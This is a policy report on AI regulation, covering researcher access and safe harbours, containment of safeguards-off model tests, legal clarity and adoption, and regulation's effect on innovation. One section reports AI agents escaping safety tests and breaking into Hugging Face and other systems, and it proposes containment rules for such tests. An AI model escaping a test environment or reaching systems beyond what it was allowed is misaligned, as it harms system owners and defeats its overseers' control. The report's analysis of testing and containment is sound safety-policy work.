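Outside researchers normally have to test the public version of a closed model, with its filters on. Trying to defeat those filters usually breaks the terms of service, so the developer can close the researcher's account. Verified access programmes for cyber work don't fully solve this, because they are mainly for using a model to test other software. The June order allows agencies to share their assessments with researchers "as appropriate", but gives researchers no right to see them or to use the models.

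American law only partly protects this work. Since 2022, federal prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith security research under the main computer-crime law. But the policy covers security flaws, and it is unclear whether a model's biased medical advice counts as one. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, rejected a proposal to exempt research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI systems from the ban on breaking digital locks. The Office reasoned that the researchers' problem was companies' control over their platforms, which a copyright exemption couldn't fix.

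The June order may make some researchers more nervous. In it, Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but he did not mention good-faith research. The order creates no new crime and is aimed at criminals, but a researcher whose AI agent strays into someone else's system during a test might not want to rely on a prosecutor to recognise that the work was in good faith.

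In 2024 a group of AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that developers offer a "safe harbor" to researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. Developers would promise not to sue these researchers or close their accounts. The promise about accounts is important because most researchers are far more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice contains something similar. Signatories agree, with some exceptions, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not endangering public safety. A company can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. The American state laws let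 developers share models with outside testers but don't require it, and give no comparable protection to uninvited testers.

An attacker can exploit a safe harbour by claiming to be a researcher, and a developer that promises never to close a researcher's account gives up one of its main defences. Registering researchers in advance would help, but it would also exclude people who find a problem by accident. A reasonable compromise would let a developer suspend an account quickly, but require it to explain why and allow an outside reviewer to restore the account.

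### Tests with the safeguards off

Testing a model without its safeguards can cause the kind of harm that testing is supposed to prevent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from an OpenAI test with reduced refusals, and Forlini reports that Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models. As more agencies, auditors and academics run such tests, there will be more places from which a model could escape.

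The June order requires protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property when a developer gives the government a model. These mainly guard against theft by outsiders, and the order does not address how testers should keep the model from escaping. The Congressional Research Service also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models could become a target for attackers.

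The September accord contains the closest thing to a containment rule. In it, the companies promised controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such access is roughly what went wrong at Hugging Face. But each company will write its own minimum standards, and the promise doesn't bind CAISI, AISI or a university.

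A common standard for safeguards-off tests could be fairly short. Testers would cut the model off from the internet, give it no working passwords for real systems, and monitor it with separate software. A named person could stop the test at any time, and the testers would have to warn anyone whose systems the model reached. The internet rule would be the hardest to follow, because a hacking agent often needs to download tools, and a test without them may understate what it can do. Testers can copy tools into the closed network beforehand, but this takes time and they may not predict everything the agent will need.

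A large developer can afford such a facility, but most university groups can't. If the standard applied to everyone, it might end much of the independent testing that a safe harbour is meant to protect. Governments could avoid this by building a few secure facilities and letting outside researchers use them, as physicists share telescopes and particle accelerators. CAISI's agreements already allow testing in classified environments, but a university researcher would probably need a security clearance to work there. The shared facilities would therefore have to be open to people without one.

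## Do clear rules make institutions readier to adopt AI?

Supporters of regulation argue that it would increase AI adoption as well as safety. They say that hospitals, banks and public agencies hold back from AI because they don't know what the law allows, and that clear rules would let them go ahead. If so, a rule that slows developers somewhat could still increase the amount of useful work people do with AI. Legal uncertainty probably does hold back some expensive projects in health and finance, but it explains much less about why the average firm doesn't use AI.

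### Four questions before a purchase

An institution's managers and lawyers have to settle four questions before they commit much money to an AI system, and the answers depend on what the system is for.

| Question | Hospital: spotting sepsis early | Bank: judging loan applications | Public agency: sorting benefit claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable for a mistake? | The doctor, the hospital or the supplier, depending on the contract and the courts | Usually the bank, even if it bought the model | The agency, which may have to defend the decision in court |
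| What evidence of safety is enough? | Results from patients like its own | Error rates, and a check for unfair treatment of some groups | Results on past claims with known answers |
| What will an auditor accept? | A record of who checked each alert | Tests that someone outside the project can repeat | A reason for each decision that the claimant can challenge |
| Will the model still be available next year? | A replacement means testing again | The bank needs a second supplier | The contract may outlast the model |

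If the rules are unclear, everyone who has to approve an AI project has a reason to refuse, because they would share the blame if it failed and get little credit if it succeeded. A lawyer who can point to a clear rule has less to fear from approving it.

Hospitals have good reason to want more than a developer's assurance that a tool is safe. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in practice. If a rule had required independent tests in several hospitals, buyers could have learned about the missed cases before relying on the tool.

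The frontier AI laws now in force barely address these questions. California's release reports cover catastrophic risks, so a hospital can't use them to find out how often a model will miss sepsis. The White House hasn't published its review framework, so a bank can't show its auditor what a reviewed model had to pass. Buyers depend far more on medical-device law, financial supervision and data protection. In the EU they will also depend on the rules for high-risk uses of AI, which legislators have postponed.

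Regulation can even make it less certain that a model will stay available, as Anthropic's customers found in June. British financial firms would be badly exposed to a similar order. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). High-materiality systems are roughly those whose failure would matter most to the firm. A law that let officials withdraw any model overnight would be clear, but it wouldn't make banks readier to depend on AI models.

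### An invented example: waiting for the rule

Suppose a hospital is considering a project that costs 10. The project pays 16 if a rule due next year permits it, and nothing otherwise. The hospital thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule will permit it.

If the hospital invests now, it spends 10 to get 9.6 on average (60% of 16), so it loses 0.4 even if the payoff comes immediately. If it waits a year, it can drop the project after a ban and lose nothing, or invest if the rule permits it and gain 6. Its average gain is then 3.6, worth about 3.3 today at a 10% discount rate, so the hospital does better by waiting even though the project will probably be legal.

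| Situation | Value of the project to the hospital today |
|---|---|
| Invest now without knowing the rule | −0.4 |
| Wait a year, then invest only if the rule permits it | 3.3 |
| Officials announce next year's decision today (average over both outcomes) | 3.6 |
| A clear rule permits the project at an extra cost of 2 | 4 |
| A clear rule bans the project | 0 |

A clear rule makes the hospital readier to invest only if it permits the project at a low enough cost. A rule that permits it at an extra cost of 2 gets the hospital to invest today, mostly because it removes the risk of a ban. If officials instead announced next year's decision a year early, the hospital would gain only 0.3 on average compared with waiting. A clear ban would leave the project worth nothing. If the clear rule added more than about 2.7 to the project's cost, the hospital would prefer to stay uncertain and wait.

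These figures don't measure the effects on patients. Banning a tool that misses two thirds of sepsis cases would end the hospital's project but might save lives.

Waiting is valuable here only because the hospital can't get its 10 back. If it could recover 9.5 after a ban, roughly as a firm can by cancelling a software subscription, investing now would be worth 3.4, slightly more than waiting. Unclear rules should therefore delay the adoption of expensive systems built into daily work much more than that of cheap tools.

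Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) make the general case in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They find mixed evidence on regulation itself, but fairly consistent evidence that firms delay or scale back investment when they can't predict the rules. Small firms suffer most because they have fewer lawyers and less money to change course.

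The most relevant example for hospitals comes from medical technology. The first company to introduce a device in a new category spends about a third longer in the US approval process than the companies that follow. First devices probably need closer examination, but the delay shrinks when regulators issue objective guidance, so part of it seems avoidable.

Some of the other evidence is only distantly related to AI regulation, such as a study of uncertainty about monetary policy. Much of it concerns companies that develop new products, whereas hospitals mostly buy them. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen recommend stable national laws and predictable enforcement. They also support regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision, but not as a substitute for settled law.

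### The reasons firms give

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms that considered AI but don't use it what stopped them, and firms can give several reasons. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, sets out the results.

| Reason for not using AI, among EU firms that had considered it | 2024 | 2025 |
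|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 52.5% | 53.6% |
| Concerns about data protection and privacy | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| AI is not useful to the firm | 20.7% | 17.8% |

Few EU firms cited legal uncertainty as an obstacle to adopting AI. Only 11.1% of those with at least ten employees had considered AI without adopting it, and 53.6% of that group cited unclear legal consequences, or about 6% of all firms of that size.

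Larger firms are slightly more likely to cite legal uncertainty as a reason for not using AI. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports Eurostat's 2025 finding that legal uncertainty deterred 7.5% of all firms with 50 to 249 employees and 8.1% of all larger firms. Cost deterred about 5.5% in both groups, and lack of expertise deterred more than 10%.

Markeviciute infers that most companies see AI as useful, because only about 2% gave lack of usefulness as a reason for not using it. But that 2% leaves out firms that never considered AI, and German data suggest there are many of them. *Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* (2026), from Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB), reports that two thirds of German workplaces did not use AI in the second half of 2025, and that 88% of those saw no suitable use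 for it. Even among the non-users whose tasks AI could speed up most, 85% saw no suitable use.

A clearer law would not help these workplaces until someone there thought of a use for AI. The institute advises trying AI on specific tasks, because some of the technology's potential seems to be going unused.

The same study also contains the best survey evidence for the adoption argument. About a third of non-users cited legal uncertainty and data protection, especially in finance and health, two of the sectors that supporters of clear rules have in mind. But about a third also cited missing knowledge, and similar shares cited a lack of skilled staff, incompatible IT systems and inadequate data. A hospital with several of these problems would still be unable to adopt AI after its legal concerns were resolved.

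Some firms are also uncertain about rules that are already clear. A small company might read that fines under the EU's AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover and assume it could be fined €15 million. The AI Council at BCCI points out that small and medium-sized firms face whichever amount is lower. A company with a turnover of €5 million therefore risks at most €150,000 for a breach in this category. A short guide would correct that misunderstanding without any change to the law.

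### What firms have done

Firms' use of AI gives a more optimistic picture than their answers about obstacles. Germany's statistics office, Destatis, reports in *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) that the share of firms using AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026. During that year, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI. Adoption in Germany therefore grew while the rules were still unsettled, though legal uncertainty may have slowed it.

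The postponement could even have helped adoption a little. A company planning a project in autumn 2026 knew that the high-risk rules wouldn't apply for more than a year, which is long enough for a cheap project to pay for itself but too short for a hospital installing a system it expects to use for ten years.

Differences in AI adoption between EU countries are also hard to blame on the AI Act. The Act is the same across the EU, but in 2025 only 8.6% of Bulgarian firms used AI, compared with about 20% of all EU firms. The share of Bulgarian firms citing legal uncertainty fell slightly that year, while the EU share rose. Among Bulgarian firms that had considered AI, the share citing a lack of expertise rose from 62% to 73%.

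AI use also rises with company size. Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026) puts use at 33% among German firms with fewer than 50 employees and 73% among those with at least 250. Legal uncertainty might partly explain the gap, since large firms can more easily afford lawyers, but so might their greater ability to hire programmers.

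Most of the AI that German firms use is relatively easy to give up. Of the firms that use AI, 59% generate images, video or audio and 54% analyse text, while 27% automate workflows or decisions and 5% run machines that move on their own. Engels and Scheufen (2026) found in *KI in Unternehmen* that six in ten firms in industry and related services now use AI, up from just under four in ten in 2024, but that many have only free tools. Bitkom, an industry association, likewise reported in *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) that use had nearly tripled in two years, to 57%, but that nine in ten firms saw themselves as just starting out.

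This pattern would appear if unclear rules mainly delayed projects that are expensive to reverse. But it would also appear if rules made no difference, because free tools are easier to adopt than an automated loan department under any law. The German figures can't show which explanation is right.

### Finance without an AI law

Eurostat's survey excludes banks and the rest of the financial sector, but British evidence fills part of the gap. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the Bank's fourth survey of the sector with the FCA. Drawing on that survey, Jakubowski (2026) reports in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* that most firms now use AI but few let it trade on its own.

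Britain's financial sector has embraced AI without special AI rules. *No new rules as U.K. financial services sector champions AI* (Hodge, 2026) reported in July that Britain was not planning any. Banks already had a supervisor and a large rulebook, and they could ask how the rulebook applied to a new tool. The FCA has since published some of the answers in *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice, partly from schemes in which firms test AI with the regulator's support.

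Supporters of clear rules can fairly count this as a success for familiar supervision, while opponents of new AI laws can point out that the sector adopted AI without one. The 86% adoption rate doesn't show how much the supervision contributed, because banks also have more money, data and technical staff than most businesses. The caution about autonomous trading might reflect unclear rules or a sensible fear of losing large sums within seconds.

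### Approved medical devices that few doctors use

Medical devices are a better test, because American regulators have long had a procedure for approving AI that reads scans or helps with diagnosis, and developers have used it heavily. If a lack of legal permission were the main obstacle, many doctors should have started using the approved devices.

Kevin Wu and colleagues searched about 11 billion insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes created specifically for medical AI (*Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, 2023). Regulators had authorised more than 500 AI devices by then, but only two uses had passed 10,000 claims: assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease. Use was concentrated in wealthier and metropolitan areas and around academic hospitals.

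The method doesn't count AI that hospitals use without billing for it separately, so actual use was higher. The data are also more than three years old. Even so, approval alone evidently didn't lead to wide use. A hospital also has to get paid for using the device, connect it to its records and persuade its doctors that it helps.

A regulator can avoid making approval harder than the risk justifies. The World Economic Forum's *The Regulatory Frontier* (2026) describes Singapore's four tiers for medical software. A wellness app faces light requirements, while a program that analyses medical images or guides treatment must pass rigorous tests. The Forum credits the system with faster access to safe products but doesn't compare Singapore with a similar country that lacks the tiers.

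Its more striking example is Kenya, where the central bank let phone companies offer mobile money under dedicated supervision, without a full banking licence. Within a few years, more than 80% of Kenyan adults were making mobile payments. The rule was clear, but it was also much cheaper to comply with than a banking licence, and it permitted something that millions of people wanted. In terms of the invented hospital, Kenya both raised the chance of permission and cut the cost of compliance, so it would be a mistake to credit clarity with the whole result.

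### Do people trust certified AI more?

Rules might also encourage adoption by reassuring the public. Patients who trust a certified system may agree to its use, which would make hospitals readier to buy it.

There is some experimental evidence that clear rules make institutions readier to adopt AI. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels raised trust and stated willingness to use AI, more so when the stakes were high. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report only small improvements in consumer trust from privacy law.

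*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised experiment with more than a thousand American managers. Those who read about possible AI regulation gave more weight to safety, privacy and discrimination. They also became less willing to adopt AI, and planned to spend more on strategy and less on software and training.

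The two results are compatible because a user who sees a label learns that someone has already done the checking, while a manager who reads about a regulation learns that there is checking to do. The managers also read about proposals rather than settled rules, so their reluctance may partly have been a reaction to uncertainty. Both experiments measured what people said they would do, and both predate today's models, so they are a poor basis for predicting how many hospitals would buy a certified system.

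A label can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. An auditor who checked only that the sepsis tool's developer had validated it would have truthfully certified a tool that missed most cases. The coming Illinois audits will have a similar limit, since they don't have to include any test of the model. A certificate is useful to a hospital only if it covers the hospital's own use of the system, with patients like its own.

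### Rules that go out of date

Clear rules tend to be specific, and specific rules go out of date quickly when developers release new models every few months. If a hospital's certificate covers one version of a model and certification takes six months, the developer will probably have replaced that version before the hospital can use it. The hospital must then use the old version, if the developer still offers it, or wait for the new one to be tested.

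A rule can avoid some of this by setting a standard for the task instead of approving a particular model. For example, a regulator could require a sepsis tool to detect a minimum share of cases in a fixed set of patient records, and let the hospital switch to a new model that passes the same test. The test would still need updating, but less often than a list of approved models.

The World Economic Forum's paper recommends what it calls "predictable evolution", in which regulators announce in advance what they will review, when and why. That would suit a buyer better than either a fixed rule or frequent surprises. The hospital in the invented example could live with a scheduled review in year five far more easily than with a 40% chance of a ban in year one. (Boston Consulting Group and the government of the United Arab Emirates developed the paper with the Forum, and its case studies are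 mostly success stories.)

### When the institution is the obstacle

Critics of the adoption argument think it overemphasises law. The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* accepts that the AI Act has had some effect in Europe, but "not as much as the lobbyists would like", and blames scarce capital and skills. Among other evidence, it cites American firms' share of the world's AI venture capital, which was about three quarters in 2025. Scarce venture capital is more of a problem for European companies building AI than for a hospital buying it. The surveys support the point about skills much better than the one about capital.

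In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs then spend years in clinical trials because of regulation and safety risks.

Kapoor and colleagues want to go on from that observation to ask whether drug testing itself could become faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. Many people instead use the observation only to dismiss the hopes for AI or to defend the existing procedures. Kapoor and colleagues support institutions as a source of stability but criticise people who treat preserving them as a goal in itself, citing bans on AI-enabled legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars. A ban on such advice can be completely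 clear and still keep people from using AI.

Delays to frontier models matter less to institutions that are slow to adopt them. Suppose a hospital takes 18 months to choose, test and install a new system. A 30-day government review before the model's release adds less than 6% to that time, and the hospital would gain far more by cutting its own process to a year. A software company's security team can start scanning its code with a new model on the day it gets access, so the review would account for nearly all of its wait.

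## Does regulation slow innovation?

Rules that reassure buyers such as hospitals and banks could still do harm if they discourage invention, because buyers can adopt only what somebody has developed. The best studies of this problem cover older rules on privacy, medical devices and employment. Most find that regulation reduces innovation, sometimes by a lot. But small and new firms bear much of that loss, and the American frontier AI laws place few duties on those firms.

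### What the studies count

Economists can't observe innovation directly, so they count things that usually accompany it.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Inventions that a firm thinks worth protecting | Inventions that firms keep secret or give away |
| New products | What reaches users | Quality: a torch app and a frontier model each count as one |
| Investment | What backers expect to succeed | Whether it did succeed, and research that large companies fund themselves |
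| Firm entry | Newcomers who may try something different | Invention inside existing firms |
| Developers' output | Work done from day to day | Whether the work was useful |

None of these measures includes the harm that a rule prevents, so a privacy law that stops a hundred start-ups from selling people's locations will score badly on all of them.

### Europe's privacy law and its start-ups

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over their personal data and lets regulators fine violators up to 4% of global revenue. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it in May 2018. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States before and after those dates in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021).

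After the GDPR took effect, the number of monthly deals in EU tech ventures fell by 26.1% relative to American ones, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the study's publisher, INFORMS. The study used a difference-in-differences analysis. The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and 30.3% for those under three years old. It was largest in the first six months of enforcement, which suggests that some investors were waiting to see how the law would work.

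This comparison can overstate the damage if investors move their money instead of withdrawing it. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a month, and the law moves 10 of Europe's deals to the United States. Europe then has 90 deals and the United States has 110, so Europe has 18% fewer than the United States, although it lost only 10% of its deals and the world lost none. The study found similar effects when it compared Europe with countries other than the United States, which makes this less of a worry.

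A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separated the investors by home region. Deals led by American investors in EU ventures fell by about 21%. Deals by European investors fell by about 13%, but that estimate was not statistically significant. American investors also became more likely to join a deal that a European investor led, presumably because a local investor could better judge whether a start-up complied with the law. Data Catalyst, a technology policy group, supported two of the researchers.

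*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the study, uses a stronger design. It also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, on both continents, which removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups equally. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2%, so it is hard to attribute the whole decline to a general weakness in European venture capital.

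The GDPR seems to have hurt mobile apps more. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the law took effect, and the rate at which new apps entered fell by 47.2%.

The number of new apps fell by half, and the number that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell by almost the same proportion, so the loss wasn't limited to apps nobody wanted. Because developers can't predict which apps will succeed, a cost that discourages weak projects also discourages some future hits. Using an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimate that users would eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps. That estimate leaves out the value of better privacy. Apps did become less intrusive, though that trend had already begun.

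A serious weakness of the study is that it had hardly any unaffected apps to use as a comparison, because the GDPR covers any firm that handles EU residents' data, wherever the firm is based. If something else changed in the app market in mid-2018, the results could reflect that change rather than the law. A survey of 650 German developers gives some independent support. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

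### Strict rules or unclear ones?

The GDPR was both demanding and vague, so we can't tell from these studies whether its demands or its vagueness caused the damage. This matters for policy because a government can make a rule clearer without making it weaker.

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, estimated that the first medical device of its kind spends 7.2 months longer in American approval than later ones. A delay of that length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

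Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. The bigger problem was that neither regulators nor applicants knew what evidence would be enough. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after regulators published formal guidance for nine types of device.

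This is good but imperfect evidence that uncertainty causes delay, because regulators may publish guidance once they are comfortable with a type of device, in which case approvals would have sped up somewhat anyway. The delay also seems to affect who innovates. Firms short of money made up a 25% to 52% smaller share of first entrants than of followers.

Strictness itself also slows innovation. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied cases where American regulators relaxed the rules for some types of device but not others. Firms, especially small and inexperienced ones, then developed more and better new technologies for the device types with relaxed rules. So clearer guidance would recover some of the lost innovation, but probably not all of it.

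A long approval process can also reduce the reward for inventing. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the EU's device rules, notes that a patent runs from the day of filing, so each extra month of assessment means one less month of protected sales. Makers of new medicines can get some of that time back in Europe, but device makers can't. The review adds that, until recently, the evidence that these delays reduced innovation came largely from companies' own reports.

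Frontier developers are in much the same position as Stern's first entrants, because each new model may have abilities that no regulator has assessed before. On this evidence, the White House's decision not to publish its testing framework could slow innovation more than the 30 days it allows for a review.

### French firms that stop at 49 employees

Many rules apply only to firms above a certain size, which gives small firms a reason not to grow. A French firm that hires its 50th employee must set up a works council with a minimum budget, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen show in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below this threshold.

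Firms just below 50 employees might be less inventive, so the economists also looked at what happened when a firm's export markets suddenly grew. Most firms responded by innovating more, but those just under the threshold responded much less, apparently because they didn't want to grow past it.

Using a model of the whole economy, the economists then estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss was confined to incremental patents. A firm that expects to cross the threshold has good reason to try for an innovation big enough to justify the cost of the rules.

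These are labour rules and don't restrict what a firm may sell, so the 5.7% can't be applied to AI. The behaviour near the threshold is more relevant, because the American state laws have thresholds too, and a company could avoid those laws by training a model just below the limit of 10^26 operations. A developer trying to build the world's best model is unlikely to do so, because staying below the limit would hinder it far more than the paperwork would.

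### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later. Three papers used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to measure how the sudden loss of ChatGPT affected software developers, and reached different conclusions.

| Study | Developers compared | Period after the ban began | Main result |
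|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Five business days | About 50% fewer developers releasing software for two days, then recovery |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four business days | No overall effect on experienced developers; others slightly more active |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Four weeks of ban, four weeks afterwards | Productivity down 6.4% |

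Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found the 50% fall in one measure, whether a developer released a finished version of a program that day. Only 2.4% of the developers did so on a typical day. The fall appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and the paper's broader measures of output showed no clear fall.

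The same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used a larger sample. In that sample, experienced developers did slightly less of their routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two business days. The economists suggest that less experienced developers had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes because they were slow to spot them.

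*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for novices, whose productivity suffered most. It followed developers from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it, which is a better test because a programming task often takes longer than four days. Developers also took up new programming languages 8.4% less during the ban, and reviewed and discussed each other's code 9.6% more after it ended.

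A loss of around 6% is therefore the best of the three estimates, but it comes from a loosely enforced restriction on a model much less capable than today's. Italians could get round the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and coding tools such as GitHub Copilot kept working. Today's models do far more of a programmer's job, so losing all of them would cause a much larger loss. The loss might be smaller if only one of several good models became unavailable, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

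### Rules that stimulate invention

Regulation can also lead firms to pursue inventions they would otherwise have ignored. The economist Michael Porter made this argument about environmental rules in 1991, and researchers now distinguish three versions of it. In the mildest version, rules redirect innovation, for instance towards cleaner engines. In a stronger version, they cause some innovation that would not otherwise have happened. In the strongest, firms gain enough from the new ideas to become more productive than they would have been without the rules.

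Meyers and de Streel (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, written for CERRE, a European research centre on regulation. They consider the first two versions reasonably well supported and the third controversial. The project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter rules, but also several regulators.

The clearest cases of regulation helping innovation are outside software. Europe required a single standard for mobile phone networks, GSM, while American companies backed competing ones. Nokia and Ericsson could then sell the same equipment across the continent, and they became world leaders. Carbon pricing made clean technology more profitable and let firms choose how to cut emissions.

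Several studies of the Porter argument find that innovation rises as rules get stricter, up to a point, and then falls. A very weak rule costs firms money without changing what they do. A stricter rule makes it worth looking for a better method, but if it is too strict, firms leave the market.

Meyers and de Streel doubt that digital rules work as well as environmental ones. Regulators can measure a tonne of carbon, but they have no such unit for privacy or safety, so they can't easily tell whether a rule is too strict. Digital technology also changes quickly, and its breakthroughs often come from unexpected firms. The European Commission hoped that the GDPR would create a European industry in privacy-protecting software, but American companies now lead the field.

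They also argue that a rule stimulates invention only if firms have a realistic way to meet it. In AI safety, they have one for some problems but not others. In two months, Anthropic cut by about 85% the number of biology requests that its filter diverted, so a rule that penalised both missed attacks and false positives might speed up such work. But no developer knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a law that demanded immunity would fall on the side of the upside-down U where stricter rules reduce invention.

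Some supporters of the EU's AI Act go much further. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, call regulation the foundation of innovation and point to aviation. The chance of a fatal crash in North America was about 1 in 25,000 per departure in 1959, and it is now about 1 in 29 million in the United States or the EU. Safety rules surely contributed, but aircraft and navigation also improved enormously over those decades, and the paper doesn't try to separate the causes. (Two of its authors work for companies in the Adevinta group, which runs online marketplaces.)

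### What does AI law cost a developer?

The burden of complying with an AI law depends heavily on how much else the developer spends. A hypothetical developer that hires 20 people for this work at $300,000 each and spends another $2 million on audits and legal advice would pay $8 million a year.

Suppose that a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, it would cost about $14 million.

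| The $8 million compliance bill as a share of | Share |
|---|---|
| One training run at the American threshold | 6% |
| One training run at the EU threshold | 58% |
| Yearly revenue of $500 million | 1.6% |

Real developers also pay for staff, failed experiments and running the model for customers, so the true shares of total spending would be lower. The leading companies already do much of this work voluntarily, which lowers the extra cost further. For them, that cost is too small to affect whether they build the next model.

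The EU bases its strictest duties on the model, not the developer's revenue, so a start-up that trains one model just over the threshold could face duties designed for Google. It might need far fewer than 20 people to comply, but part of the cost is the same for a firm of any size. According to Meyers and de Streel, much of the research that finds the GDPR harmful to innovation attributes the harm to costs that the largest companies could absorb and smaller rivals couldn't. They recommend rules that apply only to certain firms, such as those with market power. The American revenue threshold also limits which firms are covered.

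Delay can cost a large developer more than compliance does. If a model would bring in $500 million a year, a 30-day hold postpones about $41 million in sales, five times the hypothetical compliance bill. Some of those sales will come later, but others will go to a competitor whose model is already available.

### Late launches and postponed rules

A product's late launch in Europe is poor evidence against any one law, though opponents of the AI Act often cite such delays. The company may also be waiting for legal advice on privacy or competition rules, for translations, or for enough computing power to serve more users. It knows the reason but may prefer to blame a law it wants changed.

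The AI Act did not cause either of the two clearest cases of Europeans losing access to a leading model. Italy's data protection authority acted under the GDPR in 2023, before the AI Act existed, and the US government forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Companies may still have delayed other launches because of the AI Act, but a fair test would need to compare the launch dates of many products in the EU and in similar countries outside it, such as Switzerland and Norway.

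According to Meyers and de Streel, the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI on the grounds that industry-led technical standards weren't ready. This reason is sensible because a developer can't design a product to meet a standard that doesn't exist. The postponement also spares firms from spending money on guesses that may turn out wrong.

But Meyers and de Streel worry about the precedent set by delaying the AI Act. Companies help write the standards, so they could work slowly in the hope of another delay. Carmakers had years to prepare for Europe's ban on combustion engines, and Meyers and de Streel think the industry put more effort into cheating emissions tests than into preparing. Firms that prepared for the AI Act on time have also seen that their slower competitors faced no consequences.

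### What carries over to a handful of developers

Of the findings about the GDPR, the fall in firm entry applies least well to frontier AI. The GDPR affected millions of apps and start-ups, while the heaviest duties in frontier AI law fall on perhaps a dozen companies. Few companies could afford to enter the frontier market even without rules, and a compliance bill of a few million dollars would deter hardly any of those that could.

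Delays may do more damage in AI than they did under the GDPR, because a rule can affect many more firms than it binds. After a third of apps disappeared, users could still use the rest. But if regulators delay a frontier model, every start-up that planned to build a product on it also has to wait, even if no AI law applies to that start-up.

Stern's result on uncertainty probably applies best to frontier AI, since large companies also need to know what evidence a regulator will accept. But large companies can ask the regulator directly, which smaller ones usually can't, so vague rules may protect the companies that already lead.

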